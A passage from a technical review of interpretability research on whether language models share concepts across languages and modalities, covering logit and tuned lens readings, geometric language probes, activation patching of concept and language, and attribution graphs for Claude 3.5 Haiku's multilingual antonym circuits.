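| Random values | 5.8% | 2.2% |

The text-like phase appeared only when the network started from a text model and its training linked speech to text within sentences. So the objection is partly right, since speech did not pass through text when the network started from random values. Too much interleaving also weakened the effect, which fell to 2.7% when five sixths of the tokens were interleaved.

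These states also contain more spelling and less meaning than the word "hub" suggests. As the model processes the spoken word "lime", the lens first shows "lie" and sometimes ends on "line", words that sound similar but are unrelated in meaning. Sternberg and colleagues did not intervene in the model either, so they can't say whether it relies on this hidden transcription.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened in Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* They played it clips with English questions and found that 52.6% of the lens's top-ranked real words were English and 38.5% were Chinese. On a clip of music, the word for music ranked high in the middle layers in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word came top on 30% of music clips but only 6% of others, so it was not just a frequent token. The shared states seem to be readable in more than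 one language when English dominates the training text less.

To test whether the model used these states, they silenced ten clips that it had answered correctly and copied the original states back in at the audio positions. This restored all ten answers when done in the early layers and nine when done in the middle layers. It restored none in the last fifth of the network, because by then the model had already moved the information it needed to other positions. The experiment shows that the model uses the sound before the late layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the Chinese or English words that the lens displays.

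Chameleon was trained on images and text together from the start, so the objection about text models does not apply to it. Its representations of images resembled those of their captions, and the colour edits worked, but its representations of individual patches did not reliably match their labels.

### Similar states, different circuits

The first inequality is easy to satisfy. An image with a similarity of 0.52 to its own caption and 0.50 to a random one passes, provided the difference is consistent. The model might still process the image and its caption in quite different ways.

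In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for those differences in Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma-3. They gave each model the same problem as an image and as text. For example, they asked how many objects were bananas, and showed the model either a picture of the objects or a list of their names. For each version they found the circuit, here the smallest set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that reproduced over 80% of the model's performance. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was 38% at the position where the model answers, 12% at the words of the question and close to zero at the image or list.

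The researchers then swapped parts between the circuits. The parts that handle the question and the answer worked almost as well in the other circuit, even though the two circuits use largely different components for these steps. The swapped parts that process the image or list did no better than random components. This fits a weaker version of the hub idea, in which images and text need separate processing at first but produce states that the rest of the model can process in the same way.

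The convergence seems to come too late for the models to make full use of it. The states for an image become similar to those for the matching text only in the later layers, after the model has moved much of the information to other positions. When Nikankin and colleagues copied these later states back into earlier layers and ran the model again, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points with the best choice of layers, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. Doing the same with text usually helped less, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

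### Agreement between separately trained models

The Platonic representation hypothesis is about similarities between different models, whereas the semantic hub is within a single model, though people sometimes treat the hub as an example of the hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the image's nearest neighbours among the other images in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions in the language model, then counted how many matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision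 models.

Two models can agree in this way, or have a high CKA score, even if neither could use the other's states without a conversion. For a single model to have a hub, the same later layers must work with states from both images and text, which agreement between models doesn't require. But that hub doesn't have to resemble anything in other models.

The evidence for convergence is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike by chance, because scores such as CKA rise with the number of dimensions and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They measured the chance level by shuffling the pairing of images and captions. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained.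 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so the question of overall convergence is still open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score can come from the architecture alone. The semantic hub experiments are less exposed to this problem because they subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs in the same model and layer.

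## Do models think in English, or does the probe make it look that way?

Researchers broadly agree that the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers of models trained mostly on English, but they disagree about what this reveals. One view is that the model selects words in English and then translates them. Wendler and colleagues propose instead that it works with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages. A more sceptical view is that the latent language depends partly on the probe, so another method of reading the same hidden state could give a different language.

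### Which words appear in English first?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models do think in English. Wendler and colleagues had asked for a single missing word. Schut and colleagues instead had four models write 720 sentences each, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, from open-ended prompts such as "They adopted a", which could continue with "animal" or "daughter".

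For each word a model wrote, GPT-4o graded the closest match among the English words the lens had shown, from 1 to 5. A word counted as having passed through English if the grade was 4 or 5. "Vessel" got only a 3 as a match for the Dutch "vaas" (vase), so it did not count.

In one French sentence about a boat, Llama-3.1-70B's middle layers showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English words before "du" or "le". The pattern was general in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. How often it happened depended on the model:

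| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words with an English match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Models with more multilingual training show fewer English matches. Training languages don't fully explain the differences between models, because French and German are main languages for both Mixtral and Llama-3.1, yet Mixtral shows more English than Llama-3.1 in both languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and shows the least English of the four models.

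The exact percentages are uncertain because some matches could be accidental. The sample lists in GPT-4o's instructions have 11 to 14 entries, many of them fragments, and "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which") in those instructions. But accidental matches should be at least as common for short grammatical words, so they don't easily explain why nouns and verbs match more often.

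The missing English grammatical words count against the strict pivot account, in which a model composes an English sentence and then translates it. Such a model should produce "and" before the Dutch "en". It seems more likely that the model selects the content in an English-like state and the grammar in the output language.

### Do English steering vectors work better?

To test whether the English-like states affect the output, Schut and colleagues added two steering vectors at once. A topic vector, such as the difference between states for sentences about love and sentences about hate, pushed the model towards a subject. A language vector, such as Dutch minus English, pushed it towards an output language. They counted the steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and was not repetitive or nonsensical.

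Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The researchers argue that if concepts belonged to no language, vectors from every language should work equally well.

Steering vectors built from English sentences could work better even if the model doesn't think in English. A steering vector is estimated from a handful of sentences, and a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more precisely. English would then give a less noisy estimate of a concept that all the languages share.

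Two of their other results fit a shared concept well. Topic vectors for the same subject had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. The researchers also mixed the states for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa, O, and a part for the language, D or E. A mixture with a share α of Dutch is then:

α(O + D) + (1 − α)(O + E) = O + αD + (1 − α)E

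The Ottawa part is the same in every mixture, so the models should still answer correctly. They generally did, with an accuracy between those for the two languages. They most often answered in English, which also seems to be the default output language of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found in its sentiment experiment that English words were only about as effective as Spanish or Chinese ones in Llama-3. That experiment used a single pair of words, "Good" and "Bad", in a model with 8 billion parameters, while the other experiment used sets of sentences, many topics and large models. Together they show that English vectors work in other languages, but not that they always work better.

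In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) made sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words, either in English alone or pooled from 11 languages. They tested the vectors in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The pooled vectors worked better than the English ones for most of the languages with less training text, which included Basque, Hausa and Javanese. The English vectors were longer, and in these languages they could overwhelm the model's own states and make the output break down. A vector's success therefore depends on its length as well as its direction, and a simple comparison between languages can mix up the two effects.

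### Different probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues applied several probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, to check whether the results agreed.

The researchers use decoding probes to test what text a state would produce. For single-word tasks, they score the answer in each language, as Wendler and colleagues did. For ordinary text, which has no single right answer, they generate a short continuation from the intermediate layer and use a classifier to identify its language. They do this with both the logit lens and the tuned lens.

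Their geometric probe doesn't use the vocabulary at all. It is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the hidden states from each language as a cloud with a centre and a spread. The researchers fitted one cloud per language at every layer, using up to 100 texts in each language. The estimated probability of language ℓ for a new state h is then:

q(ℓ) = N(h; ℓ) / Σ N(h; k)

Here N(h; ℓ) is the density of language ℓ's cloud at the point h, and the sum runs over all the candidate languages k.

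They compared the probes on four measures. Suppose that, for a French prompt, the geometric probe gives 50% French, 30% English and 20% Chinese, while a decoding probe gives 30%, 60% and 10%:

| Measure | Meaning | Geometric probe | Decoding probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | how spread out the estimate is, −Σ q log₂ q | 1.49 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Dominance | the highest probability of any language | 50% | 60% |
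| Pivot | whether the top language differs from the prompt's | no | yes |
| Agreement | whether both probes have the same top language | no | no |

The pivot rate and the agreement rate are the shares of prompts for which the answer is yes.

When the models translated between languages other than English, the decoding probe showed strong competition from English in Llama-2-7B, weaker competition in Aya-23-8B and the weakest in Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Scores on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages, rise in the same order, from 28% for Llama to 40% for Aya and 53% for Apertus. In Apertus, the target language also becomes prominent in earlier layers.

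The probes gave different results on ordinary text. On INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the geometric probe did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the lens still showed a lot of English while the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question. Both probes detected little English in Apertus.

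The geometric probe also suggested that languages mix earlier. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the dominance it measured fell sharply near the first layers and recovered later, whereas the decoding probes' results generally changed much later in the network. In Apertus, the geometric probe often ranked a language other than the prompt's highest, but that language was almost never English. In OLMo-2, a mostly English model, languages hardly mixed and stayed in separate regions through nearly the whole network.

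These differences were consistent across science, social science and humanities questions, and instruction tuning changed them little. Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. The two kinds of probe rarely gave the same top language at any stage.

### One state, two languages

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without either probe making a mistake in its calculations. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers. The first stands for the concept of a flower and strongly affects the token scores. The second records the language of the text and barely affects them. The rows of the unembedding are:

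"flower" = (1, 0)

"fleur" = (0.5, 0.1)

At this layer, states from French text about flowers centre on (2, 1) and those from English text on (2, −1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the second number. The model is reading French, and its state is (2, 1).

With the logit lens, "flower" scores 2 and "fleur" scores 1.1, so softmax gives English a probability of 71%. The geometric probe measures distances. The state is exactly at the French centre and two units from the English one, so the probe gives French a probability of 88%.

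A tuned lens could learn to multiply the second number by 20, because that helps predict the final word. The state becomes (2, 20), so "fleur" now scores 3 while "flower" still scores 2, and French gets 73%. For English text, the same correction turns (2, −1) into (2, −20) and makes "flower" even more likely.

| Probe | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 71% | 29% |
| Geometric probe | 12% | 88% |
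| Tuned lens | 27% | 73% |

The state contains both a concept that is closer to an English word and information that the text is French, so calling the whole state English or French leaves out one of them.

### How each probe can mislead

The logit lens misses much of a hidden state, as the low token energy in Llama-2 suggests. It can also favour particular tokens regardless of the text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured this bias by comparing the lens's average probabilities over many texts with those of the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

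If the lens is biased towards tokens that happen to be English, counting English tokens will overstate how much the model relies on English. But a general bias can't explain why the lens shows the English word "lake" just before the French "lac". The word-by-word results of Wendler and of Schut are therefore stronger evidence than a language classifier's label for a generated continuation.

Text in Latin letters isn't always English either. In *RomanLens* (2025), the lens shows pieces of Ukrainian words in Latin letters before the model writes them in Cyrillic. One of them is "bro", which looks like English but is the second half of "dobro", the Ukrainian for "good". In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into the Devanagari script, with the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appearing first, in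 layers 20 to 40. A probe that counts such pieces as English would misidentify their language.

The tuned lens has the opposite problem. It replaces softmax(Uh) with:

softmax(U(Aⱼh + bⱼ))

The matrix Aⱼ and the vector bⱼ are a correction for layer j. Training adjusts them to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, while the model stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues found that this removes most of the bias. They also found that the directions that most influence the tuned lens tend to strongly influence the model's own output, so the lens uses information that is relevant to the model.

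Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it might hide an English phase. Bayazit and colleagues found that it moved probability from English to the languages of the task, which could mean that it hides such a phase or that it corrects a false English reading. Although a tuned lens is good for finding out when a model's final answer becomes predictable, it is a poor test of whether another language came first.

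*Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) introduced the geometric probe and applied it to mGPT and BLOOM. The probe can mistake script, punctuation or tokenization for language. Topic is less likely to be a problem, because the results were stable across exam subjects. In mGPT's middle layers, the probe assigned 35% of Czech tokens and 33% of Icelandic tokens to Hindi. Nobody takes this to mean that mGPT thinks about Czech in Hindi, and Shani and Basirat suggest that the statistics of the Devanagari script may be responsible.

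They found no dominant language in either model. In the middle layers, the probe typically gave each language about 10% of the probability when the text was in another language, which they take as a sign of a shared space. But they tested nine languages, so a probe that couldn't distinguish them at all would give each one about 11%.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), a later comparison of 21 models, gives a reason to worry about the geometric probe. Before fitting its clouds, the probe keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most, enough to cover 98% of the total variance. The paper found that in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, this can leave just two directions out of a thousand or more. In the layers where the probe showed the most mixing, a classifier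 could not identify the language from the directions the probe kept, but it was right 96% to 99% of the time when given the discarded directions.

The same thing can happen in the flower example. If the first number alone accounts for 98% of the variance, the probe drops the second. Both centres then become 2, and the probe gives English and French 50% each. The languages seem to have merged, although the state still records which one the model is reading.

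Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98% rule, so this problem could account for part of the early mixing they report. But it doesn't affect every model, and it may not affect theirs, which come from different families than the ones Holmström and colleagues tested. It also wouldn't explain the English that the logit lens shows, because that lens uses the whole state.

Shared representations can be measured without the flawed step. Holmström and colleagues recommend a measure that counts how many of each token's nearest neighbours in the full hidden state come from other languages. Models with more mixed neighbourhoods tended to do better in other languages after training on a task in English, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.52 for the geometric probe and 0.14 for CKA.

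### What remains of "thinks in English"

The strict pivot account has little support. Grammatical words mostly don't appear in English, and the hidden states often clearly encode the original language.

There is good evidence that in models trained mostly on English, the middle layers often favour the correct English word for what the model is about to write in another language. The effect weakens in more multilingual models and can reverse in models trained mostly on another language, as it did in Baichuan-2. English vectors can also steer text in other languages, though they are not always the best choice. The language in which a model writes out its reasoning is a separate question.

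It is harder to decide whether the model computes in an English-like space or in a shared one that merely lies close to English. Bayazit and colleagues say their comparison cannot show which probe is right, and they did not test interventions on the hidden states.

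## Can a model's concept and its language be changed separately?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the geometric probe all read hidden states without changing them. Dumas and colleagues instead used activation patching, which changes them, on Llama-2-7B. If the model can express the concept from one prompt in the language from another, it must represent the two in a form that it can recombine.

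### From lemon in Chinese to book in Italian

The task in the source prompt is to translate the German word "Buch" (book) into Italian, and the task in the target prompt is to translate the French word "citron" (lemon) into Chinese. Each prompt starts with five solved examples. The researchers patched the last token, one layer at a time, in 200 such pairs of prompts. They accepted every translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin" and "boutique" both counted as French for "shop".

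The answer changed twice as they moved through the model's 32 layers, which they number from 0:

| Layer of the copy | Usual answer | What the copied state had fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | lemon in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12 to about 16 | lemon in Italian | the output language |
| about 17 to 31 | book in Italian | the output language and the concept |

After the copy, the remaining layers can still read the rest of the target prompt, which contains the French word for lemon and five Chinese answers. When a copy at layer 13 leads to "limone", those layers have retrieved the concept of lemon from the target prompt, but not Chinese as the output language. The copied state must already have contained Italian, and the model must have stopped looking up the output language. It had not yet looked up the concept, or the output would have been "libro". When the copy is made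 a few layers later, the remaining layers no longer retrieve the concept of lemon either.

Before layer 12, the state at the last token, a quotation mark, seems to contain little information about the task. Dumas and colleagues replaced it with a state from an impossible prompt, which paired random words in random languages, and accuracy did not fall. They think that in these layers the state mainly marks where an answer should go.

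The middle range is less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which are less likely to answer with the Italian word for "lemon". Those models may look up the language and the concept at overlapping layers. The order also depends on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

### Ten decoders or ninety translation circuits

Dumas and colleagues consider two explanations. On the independence hypothesis, the state for a word is a sum:

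z = z_concept + z_language

One hypothesis is that the model's internal state splits into a concept part and a language part. These lie in perpendicular sets of directions, so either can change without affecting the other. The model turns the French word "citron" into the concept of a lemon, and a Chinese decoder turns that concept into 柠檬. On the entanglement hypothesis, the state does not split in this way. The model represents "lemon" differently in French and German, and it must learn separately how to translate each representation into Chinese.

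If a model represents concept and language independently, it needs one decoder per output language, so ten for ten languages. If the two are entangled, it needs a translation circuit for every ordered pair of languages, or 10 × 9 = 90. With 50 languages, the numbers would be 50 and 2,450. Independence requires far fewer components, but a model with billions of parameters might have room for ninety mappings between common words, so the count alone doesn't show whether the two are independent.

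Lemon in Italian doesn't settle it either. An entangled model could also fix the output language first and then use its French-to-Italian circuit.

The model had not yet produced the Chinese word for "book". At the prompt's last token, the language arrives before the concept, so copying the state there cannot transfer the concept alone. The researchers therefore copied the state at the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron", at a chosen layer and every later one. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began by layer 15. After that layer, the prompt's last token had already started to receive information from "citron". So the concept can change while the output language stays the same. But a model that doesn't separate concepts from languages could also produce this result, by applying a German-to-Chinese circuit to the copied representation of "Buch".

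### Averaging one concept over five languages

In the deciding test, Dumas and colleagues used a state that belongs to no single language. They wrote five source prompts for the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and the output in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian or Korean. They then averaged the five states for the word and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

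If the independence hypothesis is right, the average preserves the concept, just as the concept of Ottawa was preserved when Schut and colleagues mixed English and Dutch states. The language part becomes a mixture, which a Chinese decoder can ignore because it doesn't need information about the input language. If the entanglement hypothesis is right, the average blends five different codes, and the model has no circuit for translating from such a blend, so its answers should get worse.

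Averaging states from several languages gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than using a state from a single language. The same happened in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which the other languages outvote a word that leads to a slightly wrong concept in one language.

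However, one of the five averaged words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have made the task easier. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They worked mainly with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over 42 other language pairs. They also required the whole word to be right, because a model can get the first token right and still produce the wrong word, such as "organizer" instead of "organ". For most language pairs, the average still did at least as well as ordinary translation.

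Körner and colleagues also tried inserting states from a prompt that only copies English words. If English were the pivot, these should be the best states to insert. They were better at first when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output they were no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against an English pivot, even in a model whose training text was half English for most of training.

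Their manual check of the answers suggests that some of the improvement can be explained without the model getting better at translating. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model might choose "avocado", but with the average it chose "attorney", because the other languages in the average don't share the ambiguity. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the average it wrote "tower". In such cases, the average specifies which sense to translate, or that the word should be translated at all.

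### Writing a definition from an average

Translating a single word is a narrow test, because the state might contain little more than a cue for that word. Dumas and colleagues therefore had the model write definitions. Their prompt lists words with definitions, such as "apple" with a description of a fruit and its skin, and ends with a new word. They replaced the states for that word with another concept's average state over several languages and let the model continue.

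A separate model then scored how closely each definition resembled those in BabelNet. In English, Chinese and French, Llama-2-7B's definitions from the averaged states were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when it saw the word itself in the language of the prompt. The scores were similar whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, which suggests that the model builds much the same concept for both tasks. Aya 23 and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends, although the researchers did not run the translation test on Gemma 2.

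This is better evidence than a single word, since the average has to contain enough information for a whole phrase. But a similarity score may hardly change if a definition of "fleuve" leaves out that the river flows into the sea, so it is a poor measure of fine differences in meaning.

### Separate attention heads for word and language

From about layer 17, the last token's state holds both the concept and the output language, and copying the state moves both. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated the two at this position by copying the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole state. They used the same word lists as Dumas and colleagues.

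One group of attention heads, called concept induction heads, copies whole words by meaning. The researchers had found these heads in a different task, where the model repeats multi-token names. When they copied the outputs of 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about a child into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote the Chinese word for "child". Another group, the function vector heads, represents the task shown by the examples in the prompt. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model answer in English without changing the concept.

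The two groups overlap. In both Llama models the team tested, the head that scored highest for copying concepts also scored highest for carrying the task.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the idea to whole sentences. They corrupted translation prompts either by putting the example translations into a mixture of languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the correct language. They then restored heads' normal outputs to find which heads made the correct next word more likely again. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning overlapped little (intersection over union of 0.13). When the team added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind, the model translated from a prompt with no instruction or examples about as well as it did with an instruction.

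The meaning vectors from one language pair also worked for other pairs, except when Wolof was involved. But these vectors carry the instruction to preserve meaning, while the meaning of the sentence still comes from the prompt. The experiment shows that a model represents what to do separately from which language to use. It is weaker evidence that the model represents a sentence's content independently of language.

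### How much entanglement could an average hide?

Independence and full entanglement are the two ends of a range. In between, a state could have a third part:

z = z_concept + z_language + z_both

Here z_both is the part specific to one concept in one language, such as the requirement that a French "fleuve" flow into the sea. This part is zero if concept and language are strictly independent, whereas full entanglement means that languages share no concept.

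The averaging test rules out full entanglement, but representations with a substantial z_both could still pass it. In a hypothetical case with five languages and no z_language, the shared concept and each language's z_both all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each language's state then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared concept. Averaging the five states shrinks each z_both to a fifth of its length, so their combined length is only 0.45 and the cosine rises to 0.91.

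A code that is half language-specific could still produce the improvement. It would also produce the control result, because five German prompts all contain the same German peculiarity, which averaging can't dilute. A code that stores concept and language strictly independently would benefit less from averaging, because every state already contains the whole concept and averaging could help only by blurring the language part. The improvement is therefore good evidence for a shared concept, and also a hint that each language distorts it a little. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) reports a similar gain without patching. In Gemma 2B, features averaged over English, French and Chinese matched the known relationships between concepts better than features from one language did.

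The language part persists through the layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) finds that Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences form separate clusters in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that simple classifiers identify the language with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the embedding, in six models. Both results are consistent with independence, which allows z_language to remain in the state throughout.

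The size of z_both matters more, and *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) gives a rough idea of it for NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. It compares words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Subtracting a separate average vector for each language, instead of one average for all languages, reduced the typical distance between words for the same concept from 0.574 to 0.411. A single vector per language therefore accounts for about 28% of the distance. Some of the rest may be noise, because a single word gives the model little context. A translation model may also share more between languages than Llama does.

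The shared concepts may depend on which languages a model has learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on the same amount of English, with or without a second language. Adding the second language shifted the English concepts, with the largest average shift in the middle layers. Patching within one trained model can't reveal this shift, because the shift affects the concept for every language at once.

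### Abstract nouns and words without a translation

Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words. They suggest that more complex concepts might behave differently, but they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

Abstractness alone may not be the problem. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, found that abstract concepts aligned better across languages than physical ones in tests of ten models. They suspect that abstract words are more frequent and occur in more varied contexts. The 398 nouns that Körner and colleagues patched also include abstract ones such as "poverty" and "culture". Rare words caused more trouble, and the model almost never translated some of them correctly from the average. For the rarest French and Spanish words, translating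 from the average worked less well than ordinary translation.

Even common words with good translations may relate to other words differently from one language to another. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity in each language and checked whether the rankings agreed. In multilingual BERT, the average correlation between two languages was only about 0.09, though still above chance. Words for nature and motion agreed less than a group that included colours, time and numerals. The middle layers may agree more, because the states came from words processed on their own and were taken from the last layer, where multilingual BERT seems to return to language-specific information. Patching would miss such differences because it checks whether a state leads to the right word, which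 can happen even if the word has different neighbours in each language.

Words with no equivalent are a harder case. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) examined 19 Korean and 27 English emotion words that have no single-word translation in the other language. In bilingual models, these words were usually less similar to their nearest neighbour in the other language than ordinary emotion words were. Both hypotheses predict this, since even in a fully shared space, a Korean emotion with no English name would have no English word close to it.

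The closest patching work on culture uses questions whose answers vary between countries. For example, GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) used patching to find the layers of Gemma 2 9B that matter for such answers, then built steering vectors at those layers. The vectors made the model prefer local answers, worked in several languages, and carried over from questions about people's names to questions about cities. Culture therefore seems to be partly separable from language too.

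The separation has limits, because a language's vector can also encode associations with the places where it is spoken. When Lasnier and colleagues applied the unembedding to Gemma-3-4B's language vector for Swahili, the top tokens included "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and those for Portuguese included "Brazil" and "soccer".

Names and cities are also easy to translate, unlike "Waldeinsamkeit", which has no single-word English equivalent. None of these experiments copies the state for such a word into a prompt in another language. The definition prompt would suit this test, because the model could answer with a phrase.

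## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku answer the same question in three languages?

Activation patching can show where a concept or a language takes effect, but copying a whole hidden state reveals little about the steps in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

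Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The English prompt, `The opposite of "small" is "`, ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word has to be the answer. The French prompt is `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, and the Chinese one uses 小. The right answers are "large" or "big" in English, "grand" in French and 大 in Chinese.

If the model had separate machinery for each language, different features would be active on each prompt. If it strictly used English as an intermediate language, English features for "small" and "large" would appear in the middle of the French and Chinese circuits. If it had a shared concept space, the same features would represent smallness and opposites on all three prompts.

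### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons are a poor guide to these steps because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, instead use the sparse features of a cross-layer transcoder. At layer ℓ, the transcoder reads the residual stream x and computes how active each feature is:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W x(ℓ))

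JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder then estimates the output y of the feed-forward part of layer ℓ from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The transcoder learns the matrices W and D. Training brings ŷ close to the real output y and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any token.

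The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model with the transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the difference between y and ŷ at every layer. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them. The researchers also keep the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected network then gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

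An attribution graph is a drawing of this corrected network. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight that connects them:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

If a "small" feature has an activity of 5 and its weight to a "large" feature is 0.6, the edge is 3. A feature's total input is the sum of its edges, so edges of 3, 1 and −0.5 give 3.5. The feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

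Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. Typically, this removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand. They choose and label the groups first, then test them by intervening in the real model.

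### From "petit" to "grand"

In the French prompt, "contraire" (opposite) spans several tokens. Early features combine these tokens into a word and activate multilingual features for opposites. Other multilingual features respond to the meaning of "petit" (small). In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the last token, and "small" features there lead to features that promote words for "large".

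Separate features detect the language of the prompt. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a French document. Together with other cues, these features activate features that promote the French word for "large", and the model writes "grand". The full graph also contains a weaker group of features that promote words for sizes in general.

The English and Chinese circuits have much the same structure, each with its own quotation-mark and output features. In all three circuits, the language features at the last token are in the first few layers and the antonym features are in later ones. This fits the order that Dumas and colleagues found in Llama-2, where the output language took effect before the concept.

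Of the 27 features in Lindsey and colleagues' multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on a prompt without influencing the answer enough to survive pruning, so the prompts share more active features than influential ones.

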